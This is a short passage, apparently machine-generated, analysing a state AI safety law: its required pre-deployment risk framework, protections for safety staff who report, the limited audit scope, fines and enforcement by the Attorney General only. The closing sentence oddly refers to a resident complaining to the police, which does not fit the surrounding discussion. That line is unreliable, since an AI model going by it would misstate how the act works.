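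The act does affect one institutional decision: whether to release a model. A company's framework must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before deployment, and the company can't retaliate against safety staff who report violations or serious dangers. But the auditor checks compliance only with the section of the act on the framework and related disclosures, and the company sets its own risk thresholds, so it could satisfy the auditor with a framework that requires little of it.

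Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is at most about 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company with these duties. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fines, and residents can't bring their own cases under the act. The act leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, so a resident who gives up on complaining to the police would have to rely on those.
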